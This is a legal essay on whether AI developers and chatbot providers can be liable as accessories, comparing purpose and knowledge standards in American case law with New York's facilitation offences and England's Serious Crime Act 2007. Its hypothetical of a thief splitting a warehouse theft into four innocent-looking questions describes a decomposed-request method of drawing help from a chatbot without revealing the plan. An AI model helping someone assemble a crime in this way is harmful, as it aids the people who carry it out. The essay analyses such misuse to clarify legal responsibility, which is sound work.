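# Knowledge, Purpose and Facilitation as Standards for the Liability of AI Developers and Their Systems

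## How the law makes one person answer for another's wrong

Under accessory liability, one person answers for a wrong that another commits. The person who commits the crime or civil wrong is the principal, and a person who helps or encourages them is the accessory. "Accomplice" and "aider and abettor" mean the same thing as "accessory" here. If a man burgles a house using a floor plan that his friend drew for him, the man is the principal and the friend may be an accessory.

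A friend who helps a burglar may be liable for the burglary, but people often help criminals without deserving any blame, as a shop does when it sells a burglar his torch. To distinguish the friend from the shop, courts look at what the helper knew, what the helper wanted and how much the help mattered. Companies that offer AI chatbots now face the same questions, since a chatbot will usually answer a burglar as readily as anyone else if nothing in the question reveals the plan. Such a company fits the traditional picture of a helper rather badly, because it may have millions of customers and in most cases no employee reads a question before the software answers it.

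A person who helps commit a crime can face the same punishment as the person who commits it. Under the main federal statute on accomplices, 18 U.S.C. § 2(a), anyone who aids and abets a federal crime "is punishable as a principal". This rule was central to the US Supreme Court's decision in *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025).

### An act of help and a state of mind

To convict almost any defendant, a prosecutor must prove a wrongful act (*actus reus*) and a culpable state of mind (*mens rea*). An accessory's act is helping someone else commit a crime, and the accessory's state of mind must extend to that crime. In the Smith & Wesson case, the Supreme Court said that under federal law an accessory must take an affirmative act in furtherance of the offence and intend to facilitate it.

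A fuller version appears in the *Model Penal Code* (1985), a template for state criminal statutes. The American Law Institute, a private law-reform body, adopted it in 1962 and later reissued it with notes. Under section 2.06 an accomplice is someone who acts "with the purpose of promoting or facilitating the commission of the offense" and does one of three things: asks the other person to commit it; aids, agrees to aid or attempts to aid in planning or committing it; or fails to make a proper effort to prevent it despite a legal duty to do so. Because attempted aid is enough, someone who gives a burglar a floor plan could be an accomplice even if the burglar never opens it. The Hawaii Revised Statutes contain almost the same text, with "intention" in place of "purpose" and "reasonable effort" in place of "proper effort". American judges and legislators have long disagreed about whether the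 law should require purpose or only knowledge.

An accessory is also guilty only if a principal committed the crime. Under the Code, a court may convict the accessory even if a jury acquitted the principal or nobody prosecuted him, so long as the prosecution proves that the offence took place. In the Smith & Wesson case, Mexico accused American gun makers of helping dealers sell illegally to traffickers. According to Amy Howe's *Justices reject Mexico’s suit*, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson objected that Mexico had never identified "the dealers who would be the principals". Under the Code, a helper is no longer an accomplice if he ends his involvement before the crime and either makes his help wholly ineffective or warns the police in time.

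None of this applies when prosecutors charge a company with a crime of its own, which, unlike accessory liability, requires no second wrongdoer. Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fire in a Pinto's fuel tank killed three people, on the theory that executives had known of the design flaw and left it alone to save money, but the jury acquitted. *Artificial Guilt?*, a January 2026 guide to criminal liability for generative AI by the lawyers Josh Geltzer and Jeff Habenicht in Just Security, treats the case as a sign of how hard such a charge is to prove.

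### Purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence

Older criminal statutes described guilty minds with words such as "maliciously" and "wickedly". Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* notes that these words have no fixed meaning. The Model Penal Code proposed that legislatures replace them with four terms, ranked from most to least blameworthy. Many did so, at least roughly. The Code's foreword lists thirty-four states that enacted new criminal codes under its influence between 1962 and 1983, though some borrowed much more than others.

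Four examples of a driver hitting a pedestrian illustrate the differences. Two come from Justice Elena Kagan's opinion in *Borden v. United States* (2021), a sentencing case.

The first driver hates his neighbour and steers straight at him. Under the Code, he acts with purpose because it is his "conscious object" to cause the result. Purpose does not depend on how likely the result is, so a driver who aims at his neighbour from so far away that he will probably miss still acts with purpose.

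Kagan's other driver is fleeing a robbery. He sees a pedestrian in his path and keeps going, although he would have preferred a clear road. He acts with knowledge because he is aware that injury is "practically certain" to follow from what he is doing, even though he does not want it. When the issue is an existing fact rather than a future result, knowledge means awareness that the fact is so.

A driver might speed down a residential street, notice children playing near the kerb and not slow down. He does not want to hit a child and is not sure that he will, but he is reckless because he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" in a way that departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave. Courthouse News quotes a very similar hypothetical in its report on Borden's case.

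The last driver is fiddling with the radio and never notices the children. He is negligent because he was unaware of a risk he should have noticed. For negligence under the Code, that failure must be a gross departure from reasonable care. An ordinary civil suit requires only a failure to take reasonable care.

Unlike the man who hates his neighbour, the getaway driver does not desire the result, but he is more certain of it than the speeding driver is. The speeding driver is aware of the risk, unlike the driver with the radio. A higher mental state always satisfies a requirement for a lower one, so proof of purpose is enough for a crime that requires recklessness.

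The Code loosens its definition of knowledge in a way that matters a good deal for AI companies. A person counts as knowing a fact if he is aware of a high probability that it exists, unless he actually believes that it does not. Courts have a related doctrine, wilful blindness, for people who take care not to find out. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) quotes the Supreme Court's version, which requires that the defendant believe the fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it.

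With an accessory, the same four terms describe an attitude to another person's plans. Suppose a man lends his car to a friend who then uses it in a robbery. The lender might have wanted the robbery to happen, been sure that it would, suspected it and lent the car anyway, or never thought about it when he should have. Under the Code's accomplice rule, only the lender who wanted the robbery is an accomplice. The rule doesn't require the same purpose for the results of a crime. If a passenger urges a driver to race through town and the car kills someone, the passenger can share the driver's guilt for a reckless killing if he meant to promote the racing and was reckless about the death.

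### Criminal and civil cases

The same act of help can lead to a prosecution, a lawsuit or both. In a criminal case, the government must prove every element of the offence beyond a reasonable doubt, and a conviction can mean a fine or prison. In a civil case, the person who suffered the harm usually sues, has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not, and asks mainly for money. Civil law has its own form of aiding and abetting, which depends on whether the defendant gave substantial assistance. An injured person can also sue a company for its own carelessness without proving that it assisted someone else's wrong, and most criminal law has no close equivalent to this kind of claim.

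Governments can bring civil suits too. Florida's attorney general has opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and filed a civil suit against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Gary Rinkerman's *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*.

Sometimes a civil case depends on criminal law. Mexico sued the gun makers for compensation, but a federal statute barred the suit unless the companies had themselves broken a gun law. Mexico argued that they had done so by aiding and abetting the dealers. The Supreme Court therefore applied criminal accessory rules to the civil complaint and unanimously found it inadequate. ACRU's *Supreme Court Unanimously Rejects Mexico’s Attempt to Blame American Gun Manufacturers* (2025) quotes Justice Clarence Thomas's concern about civil defendants having to answer what amounts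 to a criminal accusation without "the full panoply of protections" that criminal defendants enjoy.

When the defendant is a company, the court must also decide whose state of mind counts as the company's. For most serious crimes, the Model Penal Code makes a company liable only if its board or a senior manager authorised, committed or "recklessly tolerated" the offence. Federal law is broader. Since *New York Central*, a 1909 railway case, companies have been liable for crimes that their employees commit within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for the company's benefit. Under either rule, the court looks for a human being with the necessary state of mind.

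### Who trains the model, who runs it and who can see the questions

The model itself is not a candidate for liability. Henderson and colleagues observe that an AI is not a person, has no money and cannot intend anything, so the likely target is the company running it. Daily Journal's *Who's guilty when AI helps kill* likewise argues that, under criminal law, a chatbot lacks the guilty mind required of an accessory, however useful its answer was to a killer.

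Behind one answer, though, there may be several companies, and they differ in what they can see and what they can control.

| Role | What it does | What it can see | What it can control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains the model | Its own test results; no users' requests unless it also runs the service | The training data, and how the model tends to respond |
| Provider | Runs the model for users | Requests and answers, often linked to an account | Filters, refusals, suspensions, the choice of model |
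| Integrator | Builds another company's model into its own product, such as a bank's help chatbot | Its own customers' exchanges, and whatever else it knows about those customers | Instructions and access inside its product |
| Weight publisher | Posts the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, for anyone to download | Perhaps a count of downloads; no requests | The files before release; no copies afterwards |

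One company often fills more than one of these roles. Geltzer and Habenicht divide companies slightly differently, into creators, operators and integrators, where an operator both made the model and hosts it. They think operators and integrators face the main risk of accessory liability because they can watch how people use the model. When an integrator rents a model from a provider, each may see only part of that use, since the provider holds the text of the requests and the integrator knows who the customer is.

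That scheme does not treat publishers of model weights separately, but the guide quotes a Justice Department official, Matthew Galeotti, who said in August 2025 that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". Galeotti added that someone who contributes code to an open-source project is not criminally liable without a specific intent to assist a crime. He was talking about digital assets such as cryptocurrency, though he also called the law "technology neutral". His remarks describe how federal prosecutors intend to use their discretion, and they do not bind state prosecutors or private plaintiffs.

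When a model's weights can be downloaded, other people can also alter the model after its release. Henderson and colleagues think that a third party who retrains a model for an explicitly harmful use is a more plausible defendant than the original developer, if someone can prove the necessary state of mind.

### A theft planned in four questions

A decomposed request is a harmful task that the user has split into questions that each look harmless. In a hypothetical case, a user planning to steal goods from a warehouse asks a chatbot four separate questions. He asks when warehouses usually change shifts, what types of alarm they have, what he needs to hire a van, and how people resell goods in bulk. He never mentions a theft or names a building. The chatbot answers each question accurately, with information he could have found elsewhere, and he then carries out the theft.

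The user is the principal, and as Geltzer and Habenicht say of users generally, AI's involvement does not change his guilt. The liability of the company that provides the AI is harder to determine.

If he had asked for help robbing a warehouse, the request would have revealed the crime. Instead, he asked four questions that honest people also ask. Someone applying for a night job might ask about shifts, a small business owner about alarms, a family moving house about vans, and a shopkeeper who is closing down about selling off stock. Each answer is ordinary help, like the help the torch shop gave. Only the four questions together suggest a plan, and how strongly they suggest it depends on how many honest people ask all four.

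A thief could always have put these questions to a guard, an alarm salesman, a van hire clerk and a market trader, none of whom would have known enough to be an accessory. If he asks a chatbot instead, one company may have all four questions in its records under one account, possibly without any employee having read them. The law firm Jones Walker writes that courts will have to work out what counts as sufficient awareness of risk when automated systems operate on a large scale. The records might also show much less if the user spread his questions over several months, opened a second account, took each question to a different company, or downloaded a model and asked all four on his own computer, where no company would see them.

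## Purpose or knowledge in American criminal law

Suppose an employee of the AI company had read all four of the warehouse thief's questions, realised what he was planning, and let the chatbot keep answering because he was a paying customer. The employee did not want a theft, but American courts have disagreed for more than a century about whether knowing about a crime and helping anyway is enough to make someone an accomplice. *Rethinking Accomplice Liability* (2024), an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, describes a "historic standoff" over this and related questions, and quotes commentators who have called accomplice law "a disgrace" and "chaos".

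Two federal appeals judges, writing two years apart, set out the rival positions.

### Counterfeit bills and stolen silver

Joseph Peoni sold counterfeit bills to a man named Regno in the Bronx. Regno sold them to a man named Dorsey, who was arrested trying to pass them in Brooklyn. All three knew the money was fake. A jury convicted Peoni as an accessory to Dorsey's possession of the bills. Prosecutors argued that Dorsey's possession was a natural consequence of the first sale because Peoni knew Regno would probably resell the bills.

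Judge Learned Hand (1938), in *United States v. Peoni*, accepted that this would be enough in a civil case. An innocent person who took one of the bills from Dorsey could sue Peoni for the loss. But Dorsey was not Peoni's agent, so Peoni could be guilty of a crime only if he had aided or abetted Dorsey under the federal accomplice statute. Hand traced the statute's verbs (aids, abets, counsels, commands, induces, procures) back to English law of the early fourteenth century. He concluded that the old definitions did not depend on how probable the crime was. They required a helper to want the crime to happen and to "seek by his action to make it succeed". Even "abet", the most colourless of the verbs, implied a "purposive attitude". It made no difference to Peoni what became of the bills once Regno had paid him, so the court reversed his conviction.

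Hand's language was broader than the facts required, since Peoni was two sales away from the crime and had never dealt with Dorsey. Hand also worried, as Sherif Girgis (2013) quotes him in *The Mens Rea of Accomplice Liability*, that without a purpose requirement prosecutors could try a counterfeiter wherever they found someone holding his bills, "perhaps thousands of miles away". Some later judges narrowed the requirement accordingly. Baruch Weiss, whom Girgis also quotes, reads a 1962 appeals decision, *Campisi*, as confining it to helpers who were remote from the crime and leaving knowledge as the test for everyone else.

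In the silver case, a man named Backun had silverware hidden in a closet and a cellar in New York, where there was no second-hand market for it. He sold it to a travelling dealer named Zucker for $1,400, partly on credit and for much less than it was worth. The authorities caught Zucker with the silver in a Charlotte pawnshop. The crime was moving stolen goods worth at least $5,000 across state lines, and Backun's lawyers argued that he had no part in moving them.

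Judge John Parker (1940), in *Backun v. United States*, thought that a seller who knows his buyer is planning a felony is guilty of aiding it. In Parker's view the seller's "will assents to its commission", because he could have refused the sale. Parker also believed that citizens have a moral duty to prevent felonies where they can. A man who knowingly gave a felon the means to commit his crime would undoubtedly be guilty, and Parker could not see how charging a price made him less so. His example was someone who sells a gun knowing that the buyer wants it for a murder, who can't escape guilt by showing that he received full price.

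This states the argument clearly, but it is a rather weak precedent. Zucker had testified that Backun wanted to sell to him because of his trips to the South, so there was evidence of purpose as well as knowledge. Parker said this was sufficient regardless of how an ordinary sale should be treated. The court reversed the conviction anyway, because prosecutors had not proved that the stolen pieces were worth $5,000, and one of the three judges agreed only with the result. Some of Parker's authorities also support him less than he suggests. He quotes with approval a Connecticut opinion about a tradesman who sells tools to a burglar, but that tradesman acts "for the purpose and with the intent" that the burglar use them in a particular crime, which is close to Hand's test.

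The employee who recognised the warehouse plan could be guilty of the theft under Parker's view, at least if it was a felony, but Hand's rule would also require evidence that he wanted the theft to happen.

### The Model Penal Code's choice

The Model Penal Code started out closer to Parker's position. Its 1953 draft would have made an accomplice of anyone who knowingly gave substantial help to a person they knew was committing a crime or meant to commit one. Its drafters reasoned that the criminal law should try to prevent knowing help with crime, and that requiring guilty knowledge would protect the innocent well enough. The word "substantial" would also have excluded trivial contributions. The members of the American Law Institute rejected the proposal and required purpose instead.

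Section 2.06(3) of the Model Penal Code, as adopted, requires the accomplice to act with "the purpose of promoting or facilitating" the offence. Summers, in *Prosecuting Generals for War Crimes*, reads this together with the Code's definition of "purposely", so that promoting or facilitating the crime must be the helper's "conscious object". This still leaves room for argument. A getaway driver plainly has the conscious object of driving the robbers away, and he knows that this helps a robbery. It is less clear that the robbery itself is his conscious object, particularly if he is paid whether or not it takes place.

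Section 2.06(4) has a separate rule for crimes defined by a result, such as a death. The prosecutor must first show that the defendant was an accomplice in the conduct that caused the result, which still requires purpose. For the result itself, the accomplice needs only the state of mind that the crime requires of anyone. A passenger who urges a driver to race can therefore be guilty of a reckless killing, while an accomplice to a murder that requires intent to kill must himself intend the death. Girgis notes that the Code is less clear about circumstances, such as whether the goods in a sale were stolen.

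A prosecutor could not use section 2.06(4) to avoid the purpose requirement altogether. Suppose a company's chatbot answers a user's questions about explosives, and the user's bomb kills someone. Proof that the company was reckless about deaths would not be enough to make it an accomplice to the killing. The prosecutor would also need to prove that the company had the purpose of promoting what the user did with the bomb.

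States differ on whether aiding a crime requires purpose or only knowledge. Most state courts that have considered the question require purpose, according to the D.C. Court of Appeals in *Wilson-Bey v. United States* (2006), and Montana's statute uses the word "purpose". But Girgis lists Indiana and Wyoming among the states whose statutes require only knowledge. The same conversation with a chatbot could therefore expose a company to prosecution in one state but not in another.

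### Rosemond and the armed drug deal

The Supreme Court's fullest modern discussion of an accomplice's state of mind concerns a drug sale. Vashti Perez arranged to sell a pound of marijuana to two men and drove to a park with two confederates, Justus Rosemond and Ronald Joseph. One of the buyers punched the man who was showing him the drugs and ran off with them. Either Rosemond or Joseph then got out of the car and fired several shots, but witnesses disagreed about which of them it was.

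Prosecutors charged Rosemond under 18 U.S.C. § 924(c), which adds at least five years to a sentence for using or carrying a gun during a drug crime. They argued mainly that he was the shooter, but also that if Joseph had fired, Rosemond had aided and abetted him under the accomplice statute, 18 U.S.C. § 2. The jury convicted Rosemond without indicating which version it believed, and the judge added ten years to his sentence.

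In *Rosemond v. United States*, Justice Kagan (2014) first considered whether Rosemond had helped commit the crime. Rosemond said that he had done nothing with any gun. Kagan replied that a person who helps with one part of a crime has helped with the whole of it, however small the help. The Court had earlier upheld a conviction for abetting mail fraud although the defendant had mailed nothing. Rosemond's part in the drug sale was therefore enough to count as help.

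Because the law required so little help, liability depended almost entirely on intent. Kagan adopted Hand's formula from *Peoni*, which the Court had already endorsed in 1949 in *Nye & Nissen v. United States*. She added that the intent must extend to the entire crime charged, in this case an armed drug sale and not merely a drug sale. She explained that someone who "actively participates in a criminal scheme knowing its extent and character" intends that scheme. Her examples included a man who helped run an illegal distillery knowing that it existed to evade liquor taxes, and unarmed getaway drivers who knew that the robbers had guns.

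Rosemond objected that a person might know about the gun without wanting it there, such as a driver who spends the whole journey trying to persuade his partner to leave it behind. Kagan thought it made no difference "whether he participates with a happy heart or a sense of foreboding", because either way he has chosen to join a crime whose dangers he understands.

In Kagan's account, however, an accomplice must learn of the gun while he can still act on that knowledge, for example by walking away. A participant who first learns of the gun when it appears may already have finished helping, or may have no realistic chance to leave. The trial judge had told the jury to ask whether Rosemond knew about the gun, but not when he found out, so jurors could have convicted him even if he learned of it from the first shot. The Supreme Court vacated the judgment and sent the case back.

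Kagan kept Hand's words about wanting the crime to succeed, but she allowed knowledge to satisfy them when the defendant is an active participant. The timing rule would also matter for an AI company. If its staff find the thief's four questions in old records a week after the theft, they didn't know about his plan while the chatbot was helping him. But if someone noticed the pattern after the third question, the company could still have declined to answer the fourth.

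### The gun seller who knows but does not care

Kagan's rule applies to people who join in a crime. In footnote 8, the Court said it was not addressing those who "incidentally facilitate a criminal venture rather than actively participate in it". Its example was a gun store owner who sells to a criminal, "knowing but not caring how the gun will be used". The Court expressed no view about what facts, if any, would show that such a seller had the necessary intent. Justice Antonin Scalia joined nearly all of the opinion, but not that footnote.

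An AI provider most resembles this seller. It offers the same service at the same subscription price whether the customer is planning a theft or writing a school essay, and it has no role in the plan and no share of the proceeds. If its staff learn that a particular customer is planning a crime and do nothing, they know about the crime but are indifferent to it, and the Supreme Court has deliberately left open whether that is enough for criminal liability.

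A chatbot provider differs from the gun shop owner in the footnote in two ways. The owner already has the required knowledge, whereas a provider's chatbot may have answered thousands of criminals without any employee knowing about any of them, which makes the provider harder to convict. But a gun shop's part usually ends with the sale, as Peoni's did, while a chatbot may keep answering as a plan develops and fit each answer to what the user has already told it. A prosecutor could argue that this looks more like active participation, but would still need to show that a person at the company knew.

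Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, dissented in part. Alito saw "some tension in our cases" because the Court had required purpose in some of them and apparently only knowledge in others. He complained that Kagan declined to choose between the two standards and then, without explanation, proceeded as if purpose were necessary. He also accused her of confusing intent with motive. People go to work because they need the money, he pointed out, but they still intend to work. By the same reasoning, a company's interest in subscription fees does not prove either that it intended to help a criminal or that it did not.

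Lawyers who advise companies generally expect the purpose requirement to protect their clients. In their Just Security guide, Geltzer and Habenicht conclude that knowledge is usually insufficient for this kind of criminal liability, even when combined with indifference. One of their examples is FedEx, which federal prosecutors indicted in 2014 for distributing controlled drugs and conspiring to do so. The indictment alleged that FedEx kept shipping for illegal online pharmacies after repeated warnings from government agencies and Congress. Before the trial, the judge reportedly doubted whether prosecutors could prove that FedEx knew about the illegal drugs and intended their illegal distribution. The Justice Department dropped the case four days into the trial. It never explained why, so the case is only modest evidence about the law. FedEx's competitor UPS, however, had paid $40 million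 to settle similar allegations.

### How consistent are the federal courts?

Not very. Weiss went through the federal decisions in 2002, asking whether simple knowledge was enough to convict an accomplice. His findings, as Girgis quotes them, look like this. (The circuits are regional federal appeals courts. The Second includes New York and the Seventh includes Chicago.)

| Year | Court | Is knowledge enough? |
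|---|---|---|
| 1870 | Supreme Court | Yes |
| 1938 | Second Circuit, in *Peoni* | No |
| 1947 | Supreme Court | Yes, by implication |
| 1949 | Supreme Court | No |
| 1961 | Supreme Court | Yes, if the help substantially facilitated the crime |
| 1962 | Second Circuit | Usually |
| 1962 | Second Circuit, in another case | Only if knowledge is enough for the underlying crime |
| 1985 | Seventh Circuit | Sometimes |
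| 1995 | Seventh Circuit | Always, by implication |
| 1995 | Second Circuit | No |
| 1998 | Seventh Circuit | No |

In *United States v. Fountain* (7th Cir. 1985), Judge Richard Posner wrote that there was support for relaxing the usual requirement of purpose when the crime is "particularly grave". A California court had suggested something similar in *People v. Lauria*, a 1967 case about a telephone answering service. On that approach, an employee might be convicted for ignoring a customer's plan for a massacre but not for ignoring a plan to rob a warehouse.

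Four years after Weiss's article, the D.C. Court of Appeals described the law as much more uniform, writing that every federal circuit had adopted Hand's requirement that the accomplice intend the principal to succeed. The two accounts are partly compatible, because judges can recite the same formula and still disagree about what satisfies it. The decisions the court quoted differ in this way. The Fifth Circuit required the helper to "share in the intent to commit the offense", while a federal court in Washington said that the helper's intent need not be identical to the principal's.

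In *Wilson-Bey*, prosecutors said that Lakeisha Wilson-Bey had stabbed a woman to death and that Sckeena Marbury had aided her. The trial judge told the jury that an accomplice is responsible for the natural and probable consequences of a criminal venture she intentionally joins. Under that instruction, the jury could convict Marbury of premeditated murder without finding that she intended a killing, or even knew that anyone else did. Both women received sentences of thirty-six years to life. The appeals court held that the instruction was wrong and that prosecutors had to prove that the accomplice herself acted with premeditation, deliberation and an intent to kill.

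*Rosemond* settled how to treat people who take an active part in a crime, but it left the disagreement about knowing suppliers open, so a court can still cite either *Peoni* or *Backun*.

### Arguments for each rule

The best argument for the knowledge rule is prevention. A seller who knows that a customer is planning a murder is often well placed to obstruct it, and he loses little by refusing the sale. Parker came close to making a second argument, which is about blame. A person who knowingly sells a gun for a murder may not want anyone dead, but he values another person's life less than a small profit, so he seems to deserve little more sympathy than the buyer.

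Girgis thinks the rule nonetheless makes too many people liable. He imagines a cashier who sells a hammer to a man he believes will use it to break into a house. The cashier only wants to keep his supervisor happy. He may deserve blame, and perhaps conviction for some lesser crime, but it seems wrong to convict him of breaking and entering. Girgis also quotes the criminal law scholar Sanford Kadish, who worried about the effect on everyday freedom if people were criminally liable for what others do "simply because our actions made their acts more probable".

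Kadish's point is a strong objection to a rule based on probability, but *Backun* did not lay down such a rule. Parker was discussing sellers who know what a particular buyer intends, a situation most shopkeepers will face once or twice in their lives, if at all. A knowledge rule would affect almost none of an AI company's business if it required the company to know about a particular user's plan. But a company with hundreds of millions of users can be practically certain that some of them are planning crimes. If that general knowledge were enough, the company would be an accomplice to all of those crimes, and no general-purpose service could operate.

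The purpose rule has a different justification. An accomplice receives the same conviction as the principal, so an accomplice whose only help was to hand over a knife the killer didn't need is still convicted of murder. Girgis argues that the mental requirement has to be strict to compensate for how slight the help can be, since only a guilty mind much like the principal's could justify equal treatment.

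But under a strict purpose rule, a getaway driver who takes his fee in advance and does not care whether the burglary happens seems not to be an accomplice, though nearly everyone thinks he is one. Under *Rosemond*, active participation with knowledge counts as intent. This gives the right result for the driver but leaves judges to decide who is a participant and who is merely a supplier.

### Positions in between

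Several scholars have looked for a test under which the driver is guilty but the cashier is not. The philosopher Gideon Yaffe proposed that the helper must intend to aid the crime, but in a weakened sense: he need not be inclined to promote the crime, as long as he is committed to not letting his knowledge of it change his mind about helping. Girgis objects that it may be impossible to intend something in this weakened sense, since intending something normally involves some readiness to bring it about. Even if it is possible, a jury would have great trouble distinguishing a man who intended to sell a hammer to a burglar from one who intended to sell a hammer and knew the buyer was a burglar.

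Girgis would judge the helper by his attitude to the principal's plan, not to the crime itself. The helper is an accomplice if he intends that the principal form or keep an intention to commit the crime, and does not expect or intend that the principal will fail. The driver meets this test because he needs a burglar who wants a getaway. If the burglar wavered beforehand, the driver would have a reason to encourage him, whereas the cashier has no such reason. The second condition excludes from liability someone who encourages a killer to make one more attempt so that the police can catch him before he carries it out.

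The test is ingenious, but it separates the cases less firmly than it seems to. Girgis concedes that the driver could say he would have been just as happy to drive the burglar somewhere innocent, which would seem to make him no different from the cashier. He answers that in practice juries would infer intent from the circumstances. The fewer innocent uses a product has, and the more crucial it is to the crime, the more likely the seller is to need his customers to have criminal plans. The test's result in *Peoni* itself is also uncertain, because it's hard to see why Regno would have bought counterfeit bills unless he meant to pass them on.

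Girgis's test would usually clear both the provider of a general-purpose chatbot and the employee who spotted the warehouse plan. If the thief abandoned his plan, the company would still have his subscription. The test would probably not clear a company that sold a model specially adapted for writing fraudulent emails, because that company would lose sales if its customers gave up fraud.

Alexander Sarch, in *Condoning the Crime*, suggests testing instead whether the helper condoned the crime. He also argues that complicity should come in degrees that depend on the helper's state of mind. The choice between purpose and knowledge would then matter less, because a court would no longer have to treat a knowing helper either as a full principal or as no accomplice at all. Sarch's approach might suit the case of the employee who shrugged at the thief's questions. It would be harder to prove that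 a large organisation condoned a crime, because its inaction might equally show that nobody had got round to dealing with the problem.

Girgis would rather keep a single standard for accomplices and punish knowing help through separate offences. He rejects Posner's suggestion that the standard might be lower for more serious crimes, because we do not regard a person acting alone as more the author of his felonies than of his misdemeanours. Federal law already has a separate offence for terrorism. Under 18 U.S.C. § 2339B, a person who knowingly provides material support to a foreign terrorist organisation commits a separate crime with its own penalties, and prosecutors do not have to prove that he was an accomplice to any attack.

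## Facilitation offences and the rules of other legal systems

New York already has the kind of separate offence for helpers that Girgis recommends. It is called criminal facilitation, and it covers far more than terrorism. Facilitation means giving someone the means or opportunity to commit a wrong, and in New York a person can be guilty of it without wanting the crime to happen or being sure that it will. An accomplice there must aid the crime intentionally, with the state of mind that the crime itself requires. Some helpers who do not meet that standard can still be convicted of facilitation, which usually carries a much lighter punishment.

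### New York's lesser crime

The basic offence in New York is criminal facilitation in the fourth degree, under section 115.00 of the Penal Law. A person commits it if, "believing it probable that he is rendering aid" to someone who intends to commit a crime, he provides the means or opportunity for it and in fact helps that person to commit a felony.

The prosecutor must prove what the helper actually believed, so someone who carelessly never thought about it is not guilty. But the belief can be fairly weak, because "probable" most naturally means more likely than not, which is less than the "high probability" that the Model Penal Code treats as knowledge of a fact. An employee who read the warehouse thief's four questions and thought he was probably planning a theft would meet this test, but not an employee who thought that one in fifty people asking those questions was a thief.

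It is less clear whether the chatbot's answers are a "means or opportunity". A crowbar obviously qualifies, but a list of alarm types is more doubtful. A prosecutor could argue that the time of a shift change is what gives a thief his opportunity. The company could reply that the opportunity already existed and that its chatbot only described how warehouses generally work.

New York also requires that the help actually aided the crime. If a friend gives a burglar a floor plan and the burglar never opens it, the friend can be an accomplice under the Model Penal Code but isn't guilty of facilitation in New York. Neither is a company whose customer ignored its answers or gave up his plan. If the burglary does take place, the prosecutor needs evidence beyond the burglar's word that the defendant aided it, according to a New York law firm's guide, *NY Penal Law § 115.00*. This rule protects a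 shopkeeper from a customer who wants to shift the blame, but it would do little for a chatbot company whose own records contain the conversation.

The basic offence is a class A misdemeanour, with a maximum of about a year in jail, even though the person who receives the help has committed a felony. The grade rises with the seriousness of the principal's crime. Helping with a class A felony such as murder is second-degree facilitation, which FindLaw's *Criminal facilitation in the second degree* lists as a class C felony. The maximum sentence is fifteen years, compared with life for the murderer.

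Helping a child commit a felony carries a heavier penalty. An adult who believes he is probably aiding someone under sixteen to commit a felony is guilty of a class E felony, and *Criminal facilitation in the first degree* makes it a class B felony if the child commits a class A felony. This could matter for chatbots, which have many teenage users. However, the offence applies to a helper "being over eighteen years of age", which fits a human employee but makes little sense for a company.

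Facilitation suits the case of Girgis's hammer-selling cashier, for whom a misdemeanour seems a more fitting conviction than breaking and entering. But under the purpose rule he would not be liable at all, and article 115 has no exemption for ordinary sales. A lesser offence makes it easier to punish people who previously were not liable, which is a drawback as well as a benefit.

### England's three offences

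Until 2008, a man who urged his friend to commit a burglary was guilty of incitement under English law, even if the friend lost his nerve. If the man had only lent the friend a crowbar, and the burglary was never attempted, he had committed no offence. Mrs Justice Farbey (2022), in *Omar Scott v Director of Public Prosecutions*, recounts that the Law Commission, the official law-reform body, called this distinction a "major defect". Parliament replaced incitement with three offences in the *Serious Crime Act 2007*.

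All three offences require an act "capable of encouraging or assisting" a crime, and under section 49 the helper can be guilty even if nobody commits that crime. They differ in what the helper must have had in mind.

Section 44 covers a person who intends to encourage or assist an offence. Foreseeing that his act would help is not enough to prove this intent.

Section 45 covers a person who believes that the offence will be committed and that his act will encourage or assist it. He need not want either to happen. The employee who recognised the warehouse plan could be guilty if he believed the theft would go ahead and did something capable of assisting it. He would not be guilty if he thought only that it might happen, whereas in New York believing it was probable would be enough. Believing that the thief will steal if some condition holds, for instance if the guard is away, counts as believing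 that he will steal.

Section 46 covers a helper who expects a crime but doesn't know which one. For example, a man who gives his friend a van is guilty if he believes that the friend will commit a burglary, a kidnapping or both, and that the van will help. The prosecutor must list the possible offences in the indictment.

A further requirement concerns the helper's view of the principal's state of mind. Theft, for example, requires dishonesty, so the prosecutor must normally show that the helper believed the taking would be dishonest or was reckless about whether it would be. Recklessness is enough for this kind of detail, but it is not enough for the helper to be reckless about whether the crime will happen at all.

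Scott's case shows how little help the Act requires. David Sika, a prisoner in Bristol, had an illegal mobile phone and used it to exchange calls and texts with an acquaintance, Omar Scott, for about a month. Scott's phone contacted or tried to contact Sika's 61 times, and Sika's contacted or tried to contact Scott's 71 times. A district judge convicted Scott under section 45 and sentenced him to four months in prison, reasoning that the phone would not have been worth the risk of keeping if nobody answered it. It did not matter whether Sika would have kept the phone anyway.

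On appeal, Scott's lawyer argued that Sika had committed the offence before the first call, and that the judge's reasoning would criminalise everyone who rings a prisoner. Farbey rejected both points. She wrote that possessing a phone is a continuing offence, and that a person can encourage its continuation. The belief requirement protects innocent callers, and she gave the example of a worried mother, unfamiliar with prison life, who makes one call to pass on urgent news.

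An AI company therefore could not defend itself under section 45 by showing that the thief would have found the same facts in a library. It would have to argue about what it believed. That is difficult under section 46, which, read literally, seems to cover a large company's general belief that some of its users will commit crimes with its chatbot's help. The company's best reply is that each answer is a separate act, and that it has no such belief about any particular answer. But Farbey noted in the judgment that an "act" in this part of the statute includes a course of conduct, and a prosecutor could argue that running the service is one. In *R v (1) Omar Sadique (2) Zakir Hussain* (2011), the Court of Appeal held that section 46 was not too vague to be compatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, so a company could not easily succeed in challenging it on that ground.

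Much would depend on section 50, which gives a defence to a defendant who proves that he acted reasonably. He must show that his conduct was reasonable either in circumstances he knew about or in circumstances he reasonably believed to exist. Courts must consider, among other things, how serious the expected crime was and any purpose or authority he claims to have had. Offering a general-purpose chatbot ought to be reasonable even though some users are criminals, because it is useful to a great many honest people. An employee who let one particular thief carry on using it for the sake of a subscription would find the defence much harder to prove. If the police had asked him to keep the account open while they gathered evidence, he would probably succeed.

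The section 50 defence therefore partly serves the same function as a purpose requirement in America. Its main drawback is that a company, which carries the burden of proof, cannot know in advance what a jury will find reasonable.

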